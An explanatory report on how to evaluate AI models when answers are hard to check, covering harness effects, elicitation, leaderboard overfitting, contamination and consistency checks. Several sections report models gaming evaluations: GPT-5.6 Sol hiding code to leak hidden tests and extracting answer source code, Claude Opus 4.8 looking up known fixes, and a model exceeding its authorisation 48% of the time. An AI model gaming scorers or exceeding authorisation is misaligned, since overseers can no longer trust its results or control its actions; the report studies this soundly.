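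Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) didn't find the same benefit in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, choosing topics that most participants would know little about. Each person got four questions, of which the model answered exactly three correctly. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

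Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data and found that people did worse on MMLU questions they discussed with the model at greater length. This could be because people talk longer about hard questions, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but only while the person knows things the model doesn't. It therefore tells us little about checking a model that knows more than we do about the whole subject.

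Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow test. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses sandwiching for a more open-ended task. A user with little software expertise works with a model to write a requirements document, and an expert who took no part in the writing then judges the document.

### Changing one thing at a time

If an evaluator changes the model and the harness together, she can't tell which one caused the new score. The harness can make a large difference. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games.

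The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and requires a model to write down anything it will need for later moves. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises a conversation that has grown too long (*compaction*).

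These scores depend on how many actions the model takes compared with a typical person, so they aren't percentages of games solved. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person on a level scores 25% for it.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Astra was set to "max" for the 62.7% score and "high" for the 99.9% score. ARC Prize published the full set of scores, which allows a fairer comparison.

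| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At the same effort level, the adapter adds 36 to 81 points. Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% may be due to chance.

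Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and that two Stanford researchers blamed its shifting figures on rerunning tests to get a better score. The table suggests a simpler explanation, since 98.6% is the result at "max" and 99.9% at "high". Even so, quoting the highest of six scores is a mild form of the same practice.

The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so Astra improved by about 55 points under similar conditions. The 99.9% supports a claim about what Astra can do with OpenAI's own memory features, which is what most customers will want to know. It can't be compared with Sol's 7.8%, because about 37 points of the 92-point gap come from changing the harness and the effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*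 points out that many reports made that comparison, including TNW's own launch coverage.

People disagree about which harness is the fairer test. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But a person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so a harness that throws away a model's reasoning arguably handicaps it. Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee fairness, because it may suit one company's models better than another's.

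About five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI had made a similar complaint. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with Sol on the benchmark's public games. Keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so we don't know how much each setting contributed. It also changed the conversation limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, although it says the two are similar for these games.

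Separating the effects of the two settings takes four runs: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose the scores were 13% with neither, 30% with retained reasoning, 16% with compaction and 38% with both. Retained reasoning would add 17 points alone and compaction would add 3, but together they would add 25. The 5 points beyond the sum come from their interaction, and an evaluator who only changed one setting at a time from the baseline would miss them.

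### From easy cases to hard ones

When only the hard cases lack known answers, an evaluator can measure performance on easier cases and extrapolate to the harder ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of ten-step calculations right. If every step is equally reliable and errors are independent, it should get 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of hundred-step calculations right.

She shouldn't trust the 35% yet. The same assumption predicts 81% for twenty steps and 59% for fifty, and she can still grade those. If the model gets 80% and 58%, she has some reason to believe the 35%. If it gets 80% and 20%, something new goes wrong between twenty and fifty steps, and the assumption no longer holds.

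Extrapolation fails when hard cases require something that easy cases don't. The harness that OpenAI criticised discarded the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. No test on short games could have revealed the effect, because nothing had been discarded yet. A model can also do better than the trend predicts, for example if it checks its work and corrects early mistakes. Extending the trend a little and testing again catches many of these errors, but the last extension, to cases nobody can grade, can't be checked.

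Even if difficulty stays the same, an evaluator has to reason from the cases she tested to the cases she didn't. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove results about when she can do so, assuming she can question a model and see whether its answers are right but can't look inside it.

She can estimate average performance without knowing how the model works, as long as her questions are a random sample of the questions she cares about. With a thousand questions, her estimate will be within about 3 percentage points of the true average 95% of the time. If she wants an estimate for each of several settings, such as different languages, she may need a separate sample of that size for each one, or fewer questions if the settings overlap.

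Showing that a model is right in every case is much harder. Consider a task with 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion.

1. Imagine a model that never fails, and another that fails on 2,001 consecutive inputs at a random, unknown place.
2. An evaluator who tries 137 million inputs has at most a 1 in 4 chance of hitting one of the failures.
3. If she misses them, both models give her a perfect record, so she has to report the same number of failures for both.
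4. If she reports 1,000 or fewer, she is off by more than 1,000 for the model that fails. If she reports more than 1,000, she is off by more than 1,000 for the model that doesn't.

Wu and colleagues show that even small, simple circuits can hide failures in this way. But the flawed model fails on fewer than 2 inputs in a billion, so the result matters for claims that contain "always" or "never" and hardly matters for a claim like "solves most problems of this kind".

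An evaluator can do much better if she knows how failures on tested inputs relate to failures on untested ones. For example, a parity function reports whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If she knows that a model computes some parity function, 20 random tests are plenty to check whether it is the right one, because a wrong one would pass them all only about one time in a million. Nobody has shown that language models have a similarly helpful structure. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to language models, but they haven't proved it.

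### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator can multiply the likelihood ratios from a series of experiments, but only if she computes each one conditional on the earlier results.

Suppose a specialist who misses half of all flawed proofs reports no serious error in a proof, which multiplies the odds that the proof is sound by 1.9. A second specialist reports the same. If the two miss flaws independently, the evaluator can multiply by 1.9 again, and prior odds of 4 to 1 become about 14 to 1. But suppose they trained together, and the second misses 90% of the flaws that the first one missed. Her report then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the final odds are about 8 to 1.

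People running a series of experiments are also tempted to stop when the results suit them. If an evaluator runs a conventional significance test after every task and can keep adding tasks indefinitely, she will eventually get a result that is significant at the 5% level, even if the claim is false.

The running product of likelihood ratios avoids this problem. Suppose the claim is that a model solves 80% of tasks of some kind, and the rival claim is that it solves 50%. The product starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the rival claim is true, success and failure are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the product does not grow on average.

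This limits the chance of a lucky streak. If the evaluator plans to stop when the product reaches 20, its average value when she stops can't exceed 1. The product is never negative, so if it had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, that alone would push the average above 1. The limit holds even if she checks the product after every task. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

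In this example, seven successes in a row take the product to about 27, so she can stop. If the model fails once, it needs nine successes.

The guarantee should satisfy both sides of the earlier dispute about stopping, because severe testers get a limit on how often the procedure misleads them, whatever the stopping plan, and Bayesians get a number to multiply their prior odds by. But a product of 20 may not convince someone who starts at odds of 1 to 100, since it only brings them to 1 to 5.

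The evaluator also has to choose the 80% and the 50% in advance and count every task, including those with unwelcome results. The limit applies only to the rival explanation she wrote down. A model that had memorised the answers would easily pass 20.

### When a model keeps failing

Claims of inability need the same care. Suppose a model fails 60 independent attempts at a type of task. If its true success rate were 4.9%, it would still fail all 60 about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can't confidently exclude a rate of nearly 5%. By the *rule of three*, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n after n failures and no successes. The evaluator would therefore need about 300 straight failures to support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

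A 5% success rate can matter a lot if people can retry. Someone who makes 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a claim that a model won't do something. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. If Astra's result came from 60 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 5%, while 3,000 runs would lower that limit to 0.1%. Either would be a big improvement on 48%, but only the longer test would reassure someone who plans to run the model thousands of times.

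The rule of three also assumes that the test gave the model a fair chance. If every attempt uses the same broken harness, 3,000 failures may tell us no more than one. *Elicitation* is the effort that evaluators make to get a system to show its best performance, and a claim of inability extends only as far as the elicitation behind it. An evaluator can raise the effort step by step on practice tasks:

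1. Read the transcripts and fix failures that have nothing to do with the task, such as answers in the wrong format.
2. Allow more tokens and more time.
3. Allow several attempts, if a real user could recognise the one that worked.
4. Add tools and memory features.
5. Ask specialists to improve the prompts, or train the model further on similar tasks.

An evaluator can stop when several different kinds of change in a row fail to raise the score. Increasing only one thing isn't enough. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the three highest effort settings. The gains were shrinking, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that Astra's limit was around 65%, but with a different harness it scored 98.6%.

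Positive controls are useful too. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built by hand. The model could evidently read the screen and send moves, so an inability to do either doesn't explain the 0.0%. But the harness contained human ideas about strategy, so the 97.1% isn't evidence that the model could have worked out the game for itself. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

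In 2025, critics argued that AI companies were claiming their models lacked dangerous abilities on much weaker grounds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results to explain why their models aren't too dangerous to release, but the critics said the companies rarely stated what results would have changed their minds. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, without explaining how the scores supported this. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't compare them with human performance.

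The critics also thought the elicitation was poor. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on some of the tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had got 0.51 from the same model. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated a score on an AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

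The companies do have some answers. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and the critics accepted that there might be a good reason for the difference. Anthropic also argued that a model without basic skills in exploiting software is unlikely to be much help in a cyberattack, so failing tests of those skills rules out the danger. This is a sensible way to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the tests are easier than the feared task. But the argument depends on good elicitation, and it stops working once the model passes. For biological weapons, Anthropic had already stopped claiming inability for Claude Opus 4, its strongest model at the time, and said only that the model might have dangerous capabilities.

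In its 2026 article about Sol, OpenAI accepts much of the critics' case about elicitation. It warns that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation, and it traces a low score to the harness by reading what the model did at each move. OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate that score, which made its model look bad. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities makes a model look safe, so the company has less reason to look for a fault in the harness. Outsiders should ask whether it checked the harness as carefully for those tests.

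## Guarding against overfitting

Good elicitation involves trying many prompts and harnesses and keeping whatever works best, but the highest of many scores is partly luck. *Overfitting* means fitting something to chance features of particular data, so that it fails on new data. A model, a developer's choices, and an analyst's explanation can all be overfit.

| What overfits | How it happens | Symptom | Remedy |
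|---|---|---|---|
| The model, to the test | It trains on the questions or answers, or exploits the scorer | The score drops on new questions, or once someone closes the shortcut | Write new questions, keep them private, read the transcripts |
| The developer's choices, to the leaderboard | She tries many versions and keeps the ones that score best | The chosen version does worse on a fresh test | Retest the chosen version on unseen data, and limit feedback from the test |
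| The analyst's explanation, to the data | She decides how to analyse the results after seeing them | Small, reasonable changes to the analysis alter the conclusion | Fix the analysis in advance, penalise complexity, test on later data |

Most of these remedies require new data, which is scarce when nobody knows the answers. Open problems are especially hard to replace, and they may need replacing once solved, since a published proof can end up in the next model's training data.

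### Keeping the best score

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, and each answers yes-or-no questions correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. She tests them all on the same 100 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Assume for now that the versions make their mistakes independently.

1. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its random error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.
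2. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The best version should therefore score about 50 + 1.87 × 5, or 59%.
4. Its luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so on those it should score about 50%.

If 20 versions of a model each guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will get 59 or more right. A single version would do this only about 4% of the time, so a score of 59% looks like real progress to anyone who doesn't know about the other 19. Readers who know how many versions were tested can demand stronger evidence. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%, the best version would need at least 65 correct answers. A longer test also helps, because with 10,000 questions the best of the 20 should score only about 51% by guessing.

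Real versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. If the correlation between their scores is 0.8, the winner should score about 54%. Real versions also differ in quality. If their true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their errors are again independent, the winner should score about 61% and fall to about 53% on new questions. The developer has found a better model, but only about 3 of the 11 points it scored above 50% reflect higher true accuracy.

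This calculation is central to a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Companies could test several variants and publish only the best one's score. If 27 variants were equally good, the winner's rating would be about two standard errors too high. The site's operators objected that real variants differ in quality, so picking the top scorer partly selects for a better model. Both luck and quality can raise the top score, and fresh votes on the chosen variant would show how much of its lead was luck.

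Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around 20% of the site's data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. A company with more data can train its models on the kinds of questions the site's users ask, which may raise their ratings without making them better at anything else.

### Learning from a hidden test

A developer can overfit more if she uses each score to decide what to try next. Researchers call this *adaptive overfitting*, and it can happen even if she never sees the test. In machine-learning competitions, participants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on these competitions. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions.

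1. A participant submits 1,000 lists of random answers.
2. She keeps the lists that score above 50%, about half of them.
3. For each question, she submits the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

The best of the random lists would score about 52.6%. By a rough calculation, the majority vote would score about 61%, because each list she kept contains a little information about the hidden answers and the vote combines that information. On any other questions, she would still score 50%.

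An honest analyst can do something similar by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 variables. All the data were random, so no method could truly beat 50%. She had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 more as a *holdout*, data kept for the final test. She looked for variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a prediction. It was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, but only about 50% on fresh data. The holdout couldn't reveal the problem because she had already used it to choose the variables.

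Dwork and colleagues' solution, the *reusable holdout*, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout.

1. The analyst can do anything she likes with the training data, but she can't see the holdout.
2. When she wants to check a result, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm calculates it on both sets.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points plus a little random noise, the algorithm reports the training value.
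4. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout value with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, if a classifier gets 71% on the training data and 69% on the holdout, the analyst will usually see 71%. She learns that the result held up, and almost nothing else about the holdout. If it gets 71% and 60%, she might see 60.8%, which is the holdout score with noise added. She knows she has overfitted, but the noise makes it hard to exploit the holdout's details. In the simulation, the method prevented the false 63% result, and when the data contained some real patterns, the analyst could still find them.

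However, the mathematical guarantee requires a very large holdout set. To check 1,000 results to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, and these worked in the simulation. Evaluators can apply the same idea to a benchmark with a few hundred questions, but the guarantee won't hold.

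Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the *Ladder*, is simpler because a leaderboard only has to keep track of the best score so far.

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 percentage point.
2. She scores each submission on the hidden test.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, she publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, she shows the old best score again.

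If the best published score is 70%, a submission that gets 70.6% produces no new information, while one that gets 71.8% appears as 72%. This blocks most of the attack because, among 1,000 random lists, only about seven would set a new record even without a minimum step, which leaves the attacker very few useful lists to combine. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically by requiring an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

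They tried that version on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and it barely changed the ranking. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the simulated attacks. The Ladder also has a loophole if the organiser keeps a separate ladder for each participant, because one participant can use several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts that participant controls.

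### Why reusing a test often does little harm

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested whether years of reuse had ruined a popular image-recognition benchmark, as these attacks might lead us to expect. They collected new images, closely following the original procedure, and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that reuse was not to blame. Reuse should have made the newest models lose the most, because their developers had the longest history of scores to learn from.

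The follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found the same pattern on a much larger image benchmark. Accuracy dropped, most likely because the new images were slightly harder, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public leaderboards with final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The final rankings used data on which participants had never received scores.

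In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose the best of 30 training set-ups, once with a separate validation set and once with the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised scores on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons they highlight, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the image benchmarks, both methods picked the same set-up more than 40% of the time. The best-of-20 calculation suggests a bigger problem because it assumes that all versions are equally good, whereas some of these set-ups really were better and tended to win on both sets.

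Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test is fairly harmless if everyone does it, because the ranking of models hardly changes. But it is harmful when one developer does it and a rival doesn't. Even if the ranking stays the same, it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a model's accuracy is really 90%.

One explanation for the good record is that successful methods are simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had an AI research agent develop models using feedback from a validation set. They then gave a new agent the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 32 tokens, and the new agent largely matched the original performance. A description that short can't contain much information about the chance features of a validation set.

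Bertran and colleagues also tested the explanation by giving agents direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents' validation results were more than 10% better than their results on unseen data. Those advantages disappeared when fresh agents worked from short descriptions, which supports the explanation. An evaluator can therefore check a result by asking someone who hasn't seen the test to reproduce it from a brief description. In the experiment, this check caught every checkpoint that exploited the validation data, but it also flagged 9% of those that didn't, and an original method might not fit into 32 tokens.

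### Why language models are different

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from image classifiers and competitions with a single score. The classifiers learned from a fixed set of training images separate from the test, whereas a language model learns from a large part of the web, which may include the test. Its developers also get scores on many tasks at once, which weakens the protection the Ladder offers.

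In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain why a benchmark may need more test data when it scores submissions on more criteria. With a single score, few submissions set a new record. If users can weigh mathematics, coding and safety as they like, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each one can reveal something about the test. With a fixed number of criteria, the test needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows, even logarithmically, the test may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions would then require ten times as much test data instead of twice as much.

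Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, then combining the rules that did well. The final rule often came first on the test but not on held-out questions. On average, this happened 95% of the time when the leaderboard showed scores for each task, and 49% when it showed only a total. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, far more than an ordinary developer would make. They leave open how often honest development causes the same problem.

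### When the model has seen the test

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Companies don't usually publish that data, so outsiders can rarely search it. Instead, outsiders look for a drop in performance on new questions.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for overfitting in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, had been public since 2021, so they had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, while many of the leading models lost very little. If the new problems had been harder, we'd expect a more uniform drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems also tended to lose more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the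 explanation. Even so, all the models could solve many of the new problems, so contamination had inflated some scores but didn't account for most of the ability.

An evaluator can also change the rules of a familiar question. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. It did far worse, though still better than chance. This drop is weaker evidence of memorisation than the GSM1k result, because people who understand addition also make more mistakes in base 9.

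Contamination is harder to avoid in tests that come from public software projects. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, mostly bugs that someone has already fixed. A model has to write its own fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, often tests that rejected correct solutions. That's about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

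The flawed problems were useful for detecting contamination, because solving them required information missing from their descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or specific details of the problem text, which is strong evidence that all three were trained on part of the benchmark. The audit doesn't measure how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate, so its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement goes somewhat further than the audit supports.

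OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%).

If every broken task were impossible, a model that solved the tasks legitimately couldn't score much above 70%. But some broken tasks were too easy, because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Not counting those tasks, about 25% of the benchmark is broken, which puts the limit at about 75%. A score of 80.3% therefore suggests that the engineers were too strict, that the model guessed some hidden requirements, or that it had access to the answers.

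There is evidence that models sometimes pass coding tests by copying known solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped that test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, researchers at the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. When they blocked access to those records and restricted the model's internet access, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

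If the model could solve only the problems for which it hadn't looked up a fix, its score should have fallen to about 32%. Its score stayed higher, so it could apparently solve most of the others without looking them up, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. When an evaluator finds that a model took a shortcut, they have to close the shortcut and run the test again to learn whether the model needed it.

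### Exploiting the scorer

METR (2026) faced this difficulty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. For example, on one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

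| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol completes a task within the rules. This can understate its ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating hadn't worked. It can also overstate Sol's ability, because METR can only count the cheating it detects. Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol satisfies the scorer, which isn't what most people mean by programming ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

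METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other OpenAI benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models. This may well be right, but relying on the trend assumes that Sol didn't depart from it, which a good measurement would have tested.

### The analyst's choices

The trend also depends on choices. In January, METR (2026) published updated estimates of how quickly time horizons were doubling. The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The table extends each trend from that model to late June 2026, when METR reported on Sol.

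| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 28 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 17 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 11 hours |

None of these doubling times is a mistake. The longer windows understate the current pace if progress sped up in 2024, while the shortest window exaggerates it if developers just had a temporary run of good results. The shortest window also contains the fewest models. Even shorter windows can be very unstable. In February, the personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* added new models to its own calculation, which raised the doubling time since 2024 from 89 days to 100. Its estimate for the most recent six months alone was 45.5 days.

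*The garden of forking paths* (Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, 2013) explains how such choices mislead honest people. An analyst can be misled even if she runs only one analysis that seems sensible, because with different data she would have found another one sensible. For example, if she notices that the points rise faster from 2024, she will naturally start her trend line there. An ordinary significance test then overstates the evidence for a speed-up, because it assumes that she would have started in 2024 whatever the data looked like.

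The analyst can roughly correct for this by multiplying her p-value by the number of analyses she could have chosen, though it is hard to be honest about the ones she didn't run. Three windows, three ways of counting cheating and two versions of METR's tasks give 18 analyses. If she could have chosen any of them, a p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.036. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. If k yes-or-no answers are enough to record everything an analyst has learned from the data so far, her chance of a false alarm in the next step grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ.

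A more complicated explanation should have to fit the data better, since extra flexibility lets it fit random variation. Suppose an analyst compares a straight trend line with one that bends. The bend adds two adjustable numbers, its date and the new slope. The Akaike information criterion, a common penalty for complexity, favours the bent line only if it makes the data more than e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Under the stricter Bayesian information criterion, the threshold for two added numbers equals the number of data points, so with 14 models as data points, the bent line would have to make the data more than 14 times as probable. Both penalties are probably too lenient here, because the analyst can try many dates for the bend.

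She can avoid much of this by publishing her analysis plan before she sees the data, which researchers call *preregistration*. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Medicine changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference, but researchers could clearly no longer choose a more flattering outcome later.

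Preregistration still allows exploration. An analyst can look for patterns in one part of the data and confirm them on another before publishing, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends. For a trend over time, the natural holdout is models that don't exist yet. She should record in advance her forecast, which models will count, which tasks she will test them on, and how she will treat cheating.

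METR's result for Sol shows why that last item matters. Under METR's usual rule, the estimate of 11.3 hours almost exactly matches the slowest trend, although the interval of 5 to 40 hours includes all three forecasts. Leaving out the cheating attempts raises the bottom of the interval to 13 hours, which excludes the slowest trend. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could defend either conclusion. Sol also isn't ideal for this test, because the forecasts are about the best model available, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

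The forecasts become easier to tell apart over time. By November 2026, a year after Claude Opus 4.5, they reach about 92, 37 and 19 hours. Even a measurement as imprecise as the one for Sol could then distinguish the fastest trend from the slowest, but it would require longer tasks, because METR's current tasks take people a day at most.

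## Checking answers against each other

An evaluator who has no new data and can't wait for later outcomes may be unable to grade answers, but she can still compare them with one another. If a model gives two answers that can't both be true, at least one of them is wrong. If several judges independently reach the same answer, their agreement is some evidence that it is right.

A *consistency check* tests whether several answers can all be true together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general rule. Suppose a relation P between inputs guarantees a relation Q between their correct answers. If a model's answers to inputs that satisfy P break Q, at least one of those answers is wrong. For example, two questions that ask about the same event in different words (P) have the same correct answer (Q). The evaluator has to know that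 P guarantees Q, but doesn't need to know any of the correct answers.

When a model's answers are inconsistent, the check doesn't show which answer is wrong, so someone still has to find the error. A model can also pass the check and be wrong every time, as long as its wrong answers are consistent with each other.

### A method from software testing

Programmers faced this problem long before language models. They usually test a program by comparing its output with the right answer, but for some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a large road network, nobody may know the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed asking the program related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B is also the shortest distance from B to A, so a program that gives different distances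 has a bug. A tester can also pick a town on the route and check that the shortest distances from A to the town and from the town to B add up to the distance from A to B.

Chen and colleagues recommend these follow-up tests even when the first answer looks right. In one example, a program has to find a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place. But when the tester asks for the numbers on either side, 18 and 40, the program can't find them, because it skips a number whenever it moves to the upper half of the list.

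Metamorphic testing is less reliable with ordinary language, because a small rewording can change the correct answer. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports 561,267 such tests on three older language models, with an average failure rate of 18%. When the researchers examined 937 failures by hand, between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the task and the relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes one relation that causes false alarms because it requires replacing keywords with unrelated terms, and it is often unclear which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated. Repeating a test doesn't filter out the false alarms, since 23% of them recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures.

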